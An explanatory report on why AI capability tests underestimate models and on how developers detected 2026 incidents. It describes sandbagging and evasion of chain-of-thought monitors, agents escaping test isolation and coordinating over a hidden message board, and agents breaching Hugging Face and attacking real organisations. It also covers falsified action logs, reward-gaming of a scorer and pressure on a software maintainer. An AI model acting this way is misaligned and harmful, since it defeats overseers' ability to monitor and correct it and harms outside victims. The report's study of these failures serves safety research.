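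AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores at different token budgets instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is too low. Few other first findings include such a clear sign that they are underestimates. A flat curve is less conclusive, because using the tokens differently might still raise the score, as it did on HealthBench.

### The HAWK attack

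Testers can also miss an ability because they never tried the task. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, and was designed to withstand quantum computers. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that researchers using Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK.

*Beyond LWE* (2026) reports that the attack reduces the estimated computation needed to recover a secret key by a factor of 2^42, or about 4 trillion, for HAWK-512, and by a factor of 2^106 for the larger HAWK-1024. Breaking either version would still take far too much computation to be practical. But the attack recovered a key for HAWK-256, a smaller version, within hours on a single server. HAWK dropped out of the US process for choosing new signature standards the next day, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms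 for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026).

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Mythos Preview developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. It also reports that the researcher who worked with the model gave occasional project-management guidance and was not a specialist in this branch of cryptography. Anthropic says that the work took a week, and that it then broadened its search and began to find other attacks.

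Anthropic published the attack 16 weeks after it announced the model on 7 April, so the attack was found at most 16 weeks after the announcement. During those weeks AISI tested the model on simulated hacking, but those tests were about breaking into computer systems, and no score on them could have shown whether the model could do original cryptography.

Even a test with the right question might have missed the attack. The attack cost $100,000, enough to pay for about 10,000 of AISI's average attempts, and no routine test has that large a budget for one problem. The model also needed encouragement, and a model that gives up immediately gets the same score as one that can't do the task. Willison (2026) reproduces some of the researchers' prompts, including one with the line "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". At least some of these prompts come from parallel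 work on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, so they may not describe the HAWK work exactly.

HAWK is weaker evidence of how much a particular test misses than AISI's experiments are, because AISI ran the same models on the same tasks and changed only the budget. There is no known failed attempt from April to compare HAWK with, and the model may have changed, since AISI received a stronger version after the first round of tests. The case does show that a model can have an important ability for weeks after its release before anyone outside its developer learns of the ability.

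### Refusals and sandbagging

A model can also score low because it holds back, sometimes openly. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal in a test counts as a wrong answer unless the testers adjust for it.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model it released in September, shows how much refusals and deliberately incomplete answers can lower a test score. On a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. When OpenAI counted the refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score was 90%. The real figure is probably between the two, because Astra would have got some of those questions wrong if it had tried.

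OpenAI could make this correction because refusals are visible. Sandbagging is harder to correct for because a deliberate mistake looks like an ordinary one. A model might sandbag because it infers that a high score would lead to restrictions. Developers can also cause it by accident, for instance when they try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it.

### Experiments with models built to underperform

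Researchers can't easily study sandbagging in ordinary models because they don't know which models do it, so they build models that deliberately underperform, such as the password-locked ones in *The Elicitation Game*.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined both how to recover a hidden ability, as that experiment tried to do, and how to notice that a model is hiding one. Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI ran a contest between two teams of three or four people. One team built five models, some of which underperformed unless they received a password. The rest did not sandbag but had odd behaviours, such as switching languages, that might make them look suspicious. The other team had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests on which they underperformed.

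In a practice round with simple models, reading the answers and varying the prompts mostly worked, though the detecting team missed one sandbagging model. In the final round, the team classified only one of the five models correctly after 160 hours of work. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging.

The team then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed but still scored only two out of five, which is worse than guessing. Checking a model's internal activity for signs of deception, using specialized tools, worked better than reading its answers. The tools correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests, but they also wrongly flagged honest models.

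Recovery went much better, as training on one correct worked example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so it didn't establish which models had been sandbagging. Training a model on other tests, where it was not holding back, did not restore the hidden ability, and neither did training it to stop refusing requests.

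Testers who only want to measure a model's capabilities can train every model on a few examples before the test, without having to decide which ones were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this as a short-term measure. It is less useful for investigating whether a model is trustworthy, since an improvement after training doesn't show why the first score was low.

Training also worked best in *The Elicitation Game*. However, both experiments used password-locked models, which may be unusually easy to unlock, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

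### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

The Astra system card covers a model that people use, though it tests sandbagging only when the model is instructed to do it. OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A separate AI system then looked for signs of sandbagging in each model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before answering.

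When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. In a similar trial on 50 software tasks, it caught none of Astra's. The two models can't be compared on those tasks because GPT-5.6 Sol didn't sandbag on them even when told to.

The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring did no better. It detected almost none of either model's sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions, and about 2% of Astra's sandbagging on the software tasks when Astra was trying to avoid detection. OpenAI concludes that if Astra were to sandbag secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

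These results concern what Astra can do when asked, and they don't show that it has ever sandbagged on its own initiative. In the multiple-choice trial, its sandbagging was no harder to catch when it was told that a monitor was reading its reasoning but wasn't asked to hide anything. Still, finding no sandbagging in Astra is much weaker evidence that none occurred than it was for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model that sandbags strategically also has to recognise when it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 51% of samples. Because of this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were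 not substantial evidence about Astra's real tendencies.

The rate was lower in more realistic conditions. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also had 53% fewer flags for seriously unwanted actions than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra had 57% fewer, so openly stated awareness doesn't explain its better behaviour.

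A model's awareness that it is being tested could still matter even if the model doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy report by O'Brien, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and mentioned its awareness in 11% of interactions. How often a model writes that it is being tested is therefore closer to a lower bound on its awareness than to a good estimate.

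Most of the Astra figures on awareness come from tests of conduct, where a model that recognises the test might behave unusually well. A model that recognises a capability test could just as easily do its best as underperform. Awareness makes strategic sandbagging possible, but it doesn't show that any particular score is too low.

### What this means for ordinary models

The closest thing to spontaneous sandbagging in this evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which O'Brien describes. During a chemistry test, o3, an older OpenAI model, came across a note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, though nobody had told it to protect itself. But the researchers had planted the note, and real capability tests rarely give a model such an obvious reason to fail.

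Models trained to underperform could be easier or harder to catch than models that sandbag without such training. Taylor and colleagues trained the behaviour in directly, so their models didn't need to reason about it and left no trace of a plan. A model that thinks through its strategy before answering might be easier to catch. It might also resist attempts to bring out its ability, which a password-locked model doesn't do. The experiment included only ten models across both rounds and one detecting team, and the sandbagging models all came from the same base model, so its success rates are weak evidence of how often testers would catch sandbagging elsewhere.

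Astra's high scores are some reassurance that it isn't hiding its abilities across the board. It reached "Critical", the level of hacking ability that triggers OpenAI's strictest cyber safeguards. But it could still be sandbagging selectively. The models in the auditing experiment underperformed on some tests and did well on others, and training them on the tests they did well on revealed nothing about the tests they underperformed on.

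The two causes therefore need different allowances. Testers can measure how much a larger token budget raises a particular score, and the gain ranges from almost nothing in medicine to a severalfold increase in the length of hacking tasks a model can complete. The sandbagging experiments show that a model can hide an ability and that testers may not notice. They can't be used to estimate how often ordinary models do this or how much it lowers their scores, so adding a fixed margin to every result would be guesswork.

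Training a model on a task before testing it is the most promising safeguard against underestimating what it can do, but this requires at least one correct example of the task. Examples are easy to provide for exam questions with known answers, but none existed for the attack on HAWK until Mythos Preview found it.

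## Late detection in the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion

A capability test can miss an ability because it ends too soon. In the Hugging Face break-in, people at OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the attack, but different people saw them on different days and nobody connected them. OpenAI has since published a dated record, so readers can examine what people knew at each point and what they should have done.

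### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's test environments gave agents access to a shared store of software packages. The first file that agents are known to have written there dates from 20 April, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

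By 26 May, some agents had also used the store to reach the internet, which their environment should have prevented. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking test described earlier, and found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before, apparently without anyone noticing.

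Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the store knocked it offline. The next day, responders found clear signs of an administrator-level compromise. OpenAI opened a security incident, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the store and closed the route the agents had used to gain control. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which is based on an August talk by OpenAI staff. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the messages on the message board disappeared as a side effect of the rebuild, whereas the Axios article gives the impression that the company cleared the board on purpose. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or why it mattered, even though the 27 June responders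 had already found it.

### The intrusion and its discovery

Isolation failed again on 8 July, and agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, and on 11 July agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets for the site, and downloaded four private code repositories.

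The attack then lost most of its participants. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the outside investigators had identified as its main coordinators. Nobody has explained why, though Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt suspect that an external process ended them. The damage at Hugging Face is therefore a poor guide to how far the agents would have gone. They might have gone much further, or they might have gradually abandoned the attack, since they were finding little of use.

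Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, about two days after they first got in. Three days later it described the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, which it analysed with a model on its own servers after commercial models blocked the work. It correctly concluded that autonomous agents had carried out the whole attack. It didn't know which model they ran on, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely available model without restrictions. The disclosure doesn't mention the possibility that the attack had come from a developer's own safety test.

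OpenAI didn't suspect this either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on OpenAI's own research systems, which agents had turned to after 13 July. This alert eventually led OpenAI to the answer. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that, in the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

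Nobody had yet connected this activity to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked them because its attacker had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its public statement the next day.

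During the clean-up, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and OpenAI had missed. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found another version from the same family and shut that down too.

*Detection delay* is the time between the start of an incident and its recognition by someone able to act. For Hugging Face it was about two days. For OpenAI it was nine days, measured from the first access to Hugging Face's production systems until OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Measured from the internet access on 26 May, the delay was 55 days, but an internal team noticed that access almost at once. The longer delay occurred because the observation did not reach people who could see its importance, and better sensors alone would not have shortened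 it.

### How the account changed

OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, credited its own security team with discovering the activity. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already detected the attack on its systems, stopped it and told the public.

In its 28 July update, OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack. One account served as a relay, another held data, and the agents only read from the other two. Agents had also entered a few accounts during other evaluations. Fortune (2026) contrasts this seven-bullet-point update with a 23-page report that Hugging Face published alongside it.

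The talk on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, revealed that agents had been exchanging messages since May, two months before the earliest activity known until then. SC Media (2026) reported that the talk also disclosed a separate, similar incident inside OpenAI days before the attack. Most of the numbers came three weeks later, in the technical report and the outside investigation.

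| Question | 21 July | 5 August | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest known activity | No date given | 8 May | 20 April |
| Who took part | "A combination of OpenAI models" | Agents sharing a message board | About 700 agents, out of about 1,200 on the board |
| Earlier warnings | None mentioned | The outage of 4 July | Also the observations in late May and the alert of 27 June |
| Motive | To get the test's solutions | To get the test's answers | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |

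Further investigation expanded the findings in the first three rows but replaced the one in the fourth. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. The research paper behind the test led them to believe that an automated scorer would also check whether they had reached the answer in the permitted way. They spent most of their effort on ways to fool that check, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

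This surprised people who had followed the case closely, including Platformer, which wrote that until then it had believed the agents were after the answer key. OpenAI still said on 26 August that looking up solutions online was a primary driver, but it accepted that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer. The two accounts agree on what the agents did but differ on which motive mattered most.

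The test itself was also part of the cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents happened to combine.

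### How far the outside investigation reached

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and the extra time changed what they found. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 *transcripts*, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, it also provided the transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators could have identified at most about 285 of the roughly 700 attackers from the first set alone.

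More data did not always lead to higher figures. The message board's record had 1.2 million entries, but agents had split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Once these were reassembled, there were a little over 70,000 messages and files. A count of raw entries on the first day would have been about 17 times too high.

The count of 1,200 agents for 7 to 13 July is unlikely to rise much. The investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that sent each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board, though agents that only read messages or posted very little could still be missing. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it comes from an automated reading of the transcripts and some agents may have taken part only briefly.

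The investigation provides almost no independent evidence about events outside those days, although OpenAI had set the period to start on 26 June. Its scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's response and whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone else. Almost all public information about the warnings OpenAI missed therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they flagged a gap. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that wanting companies to invite outside researchers in future affected some of their drafting choices, but say they stand by their findings.

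The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. They warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated or less deceptive than they were.

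Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. The investigators, who saw the instructions, report that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only one specified security flaw.

### What Cotra had wrong

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, later listed five things she had misunderstood when she began work in late July. She studies AI risk professionally and had followed OpenAI's public statements, so her list is a fair measure of what a well-informed outsider could get wrong from the first reports.

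- *Scale.* She had pictured a few agents breaking out separately, or one agent starting several others. Instead, about 1,200 separate agents had found one another.
- *Communication.* She had thought that talk of agents "leaving notes" might be a garbled description of the summaries that models write for themselves. The team found several channels, and the main one had more than 70,000 messages and files.
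- *Goals.* She had assumed that the agents wanted the answer keys.
- *Cooperation.* Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances on their task because the results would help the others.
- *Concealment.* The agents worked hard on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries.

A larger correction factor would have helped with the first item and perhaps the second. Someone who multiplied the early findings by a hundred would have imagined hundreds of agents, each trying separately to steal answers. They would still have missed that the agents shared work, and that much of this work aimed to defeat the scoring system in general. These mistakes could matter more than the count when choosing a response. A company that thinks its agents are trying to steal an answer key can move the key, but this would not stop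 agents from trying to corrupt the scorer.

Stopping early could also have hidden the extent of the last item, the attempts to falsify records. Cotra says the team discovered it on the fifth of its six days. The falsified entries the team found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not human investigators. But investigators rely on the same records, and more skilful tampering would have been harder to find.

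### How serious it was

Cotra considers the incident far more severe than any earlier public case of agents acting against their developers' wishes. Six months before, a typical case involved one agent editing a test to make it pass. Compared with those cases, she writes, this one "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", in which AI systems take control away from people. She expects that within about six months of the incident, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She fears that later groups of agents will hide their activity better, so there may not be another warning this clear.

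Others think this way of describing the case is misleading. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) responds to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had described the agents as a civilisation, but its argument also applies to Cotra's view. Olson argues that such language distracts from the human failures at OpenAI and that the real danger is inadequate safeguards. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, has also criticised Patel for portraying the agents as human-like. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the case more a systems problem than a problem of alignment, which means getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend. An article in Lawfare had already argued in July that the event was real but had been hyped, because alarming claims about a product's power also advertise it.

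Some of OpenAI's results support the sceptics. When it repeated ExploitGym with the software and instructions used in its public products, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than 100-fold in some tests. OpenAI also had a monitor that it used on much of its other work, but it did not run it on the original evaluations. A more careful setup might have prevented the attack without any change to the models.

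Other results support Cotra's view. Tampering with the test environment and serious unauthorised communication both became more common during one of the main model's training runs. Training had sometimes rewarded the models for such behaviour. Better isolation would have contained this tendency without removing it, and would have to keep working as the models improved.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, since OpenAI's safeguards could have been poor while its models were also becoming more dangerous. The evidence supports Cotra's claim that this case was much worse than the ones before it. But her 50% figure is an impression with no defined scale, and it depends heavily on how well the agents coordinated, which the investigators' AI tools may have exaggerated. About half a year of progress is also a short record for predicting the next half-year.

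### Which warnings justified action at the time

OpenAI has been slightly inconsistent about its own responsibility. In its technical report, it concedes only that early signals "could" have led to an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same day, it says they "should" have. Neither document identifies the signals that should have been enough.

Hindsight bias makes this hard to judge, because people who know how something turned out tend to overrate how predictable it was. Judging each warning fairly means ignoring what later happened at Hugging Face and considering what the people involved knew that day, what innocent explanations they had, and what downsides a stronger response would have had.

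The observations in late May pass this test. Agents in an isolated environment had contacted each other and reached the internet, so the isolation had failed, whatever the agents meant to do next. One such case might have been a configuration mistake, because OpenAI allowed internet access for some of its work. That would have been a reason to check, and telling the security leadership takes very little effort. Halting all training on this evidence would have been much harder to defend.

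The response to the 27 June alert is harder to judge. The agents were taking a hacking test, so activity that looked like hacking was normal, and the on-call staff may have seen many similar alerts come to nothing. OpenAI doesn't say how many there were, so outsiders can't tell whether the advice to continue was careless or reasonable. But the responders had also found agents using an improvised message board to move around the network, which the test didn't call for. That justified at least a short pause, which was evidently feasible, since OpenAI interrupted its evaluations for about two days in early July. Agents had also gained administrator access a day before the alert, but the on-call staff had no evidence of this, so it shouldn't affect how they are judged.

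On 5 July, the evidence of a serious compromise was clear, and OpenAI acted on it within hours. The weak point in its response was the decision to restart two days later. OpenAI had closed the hole it found, but the leaders in charge didn't understand what the agents had been doing with their access. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. The decision to restart is the clearest example in this case of people responding only to the part of an incident they had confirmed.

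The warnings were much stronger together than individually. By 5 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents communicating, reaching the internet, moving through the network and taking control of a shared system, and all of these observations involved the same software store. Even without knowing what came next, anyone who knew about all of them would have had good reason to keep the evaluations off until someone could explain the pattern.

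Other signs look important only in hindsight. The file of 20 April was unremarkable in itself, and the note of 12 May, a request for missing data, would have looked like a curiosity. In May, agents also used exposed Hugging Face credentials that belonged to other people. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, though it now looks like preparation for it, and nobody could have predicted from these events that Hugging Face would be the victim. The unauthorised use of credentials was still reason enough to investigate, if anyone had noticed it at the time.

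The same bias affects OpenAI's account of how well it would detect such an intrusion now. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it had improved its monitors by studying this case, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar attack.

OpenAI has also changed its rule for on-call staff, who should now respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. If the new rule had applied to that alert, staff would have needed evidence that it was safe to continue.

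## Incomplete searches and Anthropic's four incidents

Alerts eventually led OpenAI to its agents' attack. Nobody at Anthropic noticed similar incidents when they happened, and the company found them weeks or months later by searching its records. Such a search can miss an incident by not covering the place where it occurred, or by covering that place without identifying the incident. *Search coverage* is the share of possible incident locations that a search examined, so it measures only the first kind of failure.

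### The July search

Anthropic began its search and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It identified three incidents the next day and made them public on 30 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of those runs, about one in 23,500, belonged to the three incidents.

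In each case a model was doing a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Each model was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company that built the exercises. The models ended up attacking real organisations.

Anthropic hadn't noticed the incidents because it had hardly looked for them. It acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

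Anthropic contacted all three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not detected the activity either. PyPI, the public registry for Python software, had automatically removed a malicious package that one model published, but this didn't lead anyone to Anthropic. If Anthropic had waited for complaints, it might still not know about any of the incidents. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the intrusion into its systems itself.

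### The fourth incident

Anthropic used an AI agent to search its transcripts because there were many of them and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The earliest of the other three dates from April.

| Model | Runs | What happened | Found |
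|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Mistook a real company for its fictional target, copied user data and deleted an account | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | July |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Gained administrator access to an outside party's system and read one person's data | August |

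July's count of three was therefore a lower bound, and the true number was higher. The January incident went undetected for about seven months because the search had not covered the transcripts that contained it. Anthropic found the missing transcripts partly by luck, while preparing for an outside review.

Anthropic then ran a much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking and records from training. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The scan found the same four incidents and, Anthropic reports, "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

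The wide scan covered about 3,400 times as many records as the July search but raised the count only to four. Multiplying July's count by ten, on the theory that first findings are always far too low, would have produced a large overestimate. The incident that the July search missed was also no worse than the others. Anthropic has studied it less, but is less concerned about it because the model tried to abandon the task eight times and a fault in the test software stopped it.

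However, the factor of 3,400 overstates how thorough the scan was, because many of the extra transcripts came from work where a break-in was much less likely than in a hacking exercise. The July search had already covered most of the obvious places but missed one set of transcripts that mattered more than hundreds of millions of others.

Anthropic's wording also allows for milder cases. On 31 August it reported that models had used various faults in the isolation of its internal evaluations, without compromising any outside system. The four incidents don't include these cases, since the count covers only known break-ins at or above a certain severity. A count of every time a model went beyond its limits would be higher.

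### How much weight the wide scan can bear

Anthropic had little choice but to use Claude as the reviewer. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need about 77 working years, and a minute is far too short to review runs like those behind the four incidents, which each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

But an AI reviewer can make the same mistake as the model it reviews. Anthropic tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor reads transcripts after the event, using Claude Opus 4.8 and a second filter. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the four incidents, and would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this.

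When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. But hiding the reasoning doesn't always help. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model's reasoning described the harm it had done, and the monitor flagged nothing when the reasoning was hidden.

The wide scan used a different reviewer from this monitor. The monitor looks mainly for catastrophic sabotage, while the scan looked for unauthorised internet access and found the Mythos 5 incident again. So the monitor's failure doesn't show that the scan missed anything, but it does show that a Claude model reading another Claude model's transcript can accept a false account of events. Nobody knows how often that happened among the 9.2 million transcripts.

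Finding the same four incidents again is a fairly easy test, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the scan. A harder test would be to plant unfamiliar incidents among the transcripts and count how many the scan finds. The first stage would also discard a transcript in which a model did damage without leaving any sign of internet access.

At the company it attacked, Opus 4.7 found user accounts that looked like the work of earlier intruders, including one with the address "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects that other AI instances left them. The accounts may have come from the other three runs against the same company, but they could also have come from runs that nobody has counted.

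The scan is good evidence that Anthropic's own records contain few, if any, other break-ins like these four. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of harmful behaviour. It also can't rule out incidents in tests that outside organisations run on their own systems, and at least one such incident did occur, at AISI.

### From operational failure to misalignment

Between July and September, Anthropic revised its explanation of the incidents much more than its count, which changed by one. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a *harness* is the software that runs a model during a test. The models had been misinformed about their internet access, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

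By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a security failure and two alignment problems. On 9 September it concluded that the behaviour reflected two forms of misalignment. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The facts of the first three cases changed little. The September account added that Opus 4.7 had deleted a user's account, but a correction the next day revised two other details downwards. The malicious package had been online for less than an hour rather than about 90 minutes, and the internal research model had entered one neighbouring system rather than several.

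What had changed was the evidence about why the models acted as they did. In July, Anthropic had relied on the models' chains of thought, in which they often described the real internet as a simulation. It now says that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its later experiments on Mythos 5 gave reasons to doubt the July explanation:

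- Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately. They judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%.
- Anthropic restarted the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the added evidence.
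- Anthropic added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet. The model then never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

The second result is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was fake, making it doubt this should have made it attack less often. The third result partly supports the July explanation, because the model did stop when it was certain the target was real. Mythos 5 seems to have needed only a little doubt about that to continue, and the faulty setup left plenty of room for doubt.

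Anthropic's reruns also undermined a reassurance it had given in July. It had pointed out that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped on its own once it identified its target as real, which fitted the hope that more advanced models behave better. The model stopped in only about 5% of reruns of that moment, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

The ranking of the incidents depends on whether severity refers to the harm done or to its cause. In July, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 had done the most serious damage, because it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, the company was most worried about Mythos 5 because of how that model had behaved, which is compatible with its earlier judgement about damage.

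Anthropic found no single root cause, but it found a likely contributor. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one included early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Staff found the version without those exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. The July diagnosis would have led to better network settings and clearer instructions, while the September one also calls for changes to training. Correcting the number of incidents would not have revealed the need for those changes.

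### What Anthropic still considers limited

Anthropic calls the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. In each run, a single model was working on its assigned task, and the company found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where the model isn't told to carry out a cyberattack and other safeguards are running.

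Newer models also did better when Anthropic simulated a similar exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models did harm only when their outputs correctly described the environment as fake.

The lack of concealment and coordination in Anthropic's four incidents is poor evidence that Mythos 5 wouldn't do either. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers a test in which Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of 19 unsanctioned actions. One agent in that test edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

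### More incidents or more searching?

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic encouraged other developers to run their own. By September, AISI, Meta and Google had also confirmed cases.

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI had run one exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats the Mythos 5 figure. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

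The Meta case became public in August, when CNN reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and called it the first known breakout by Google's AI.

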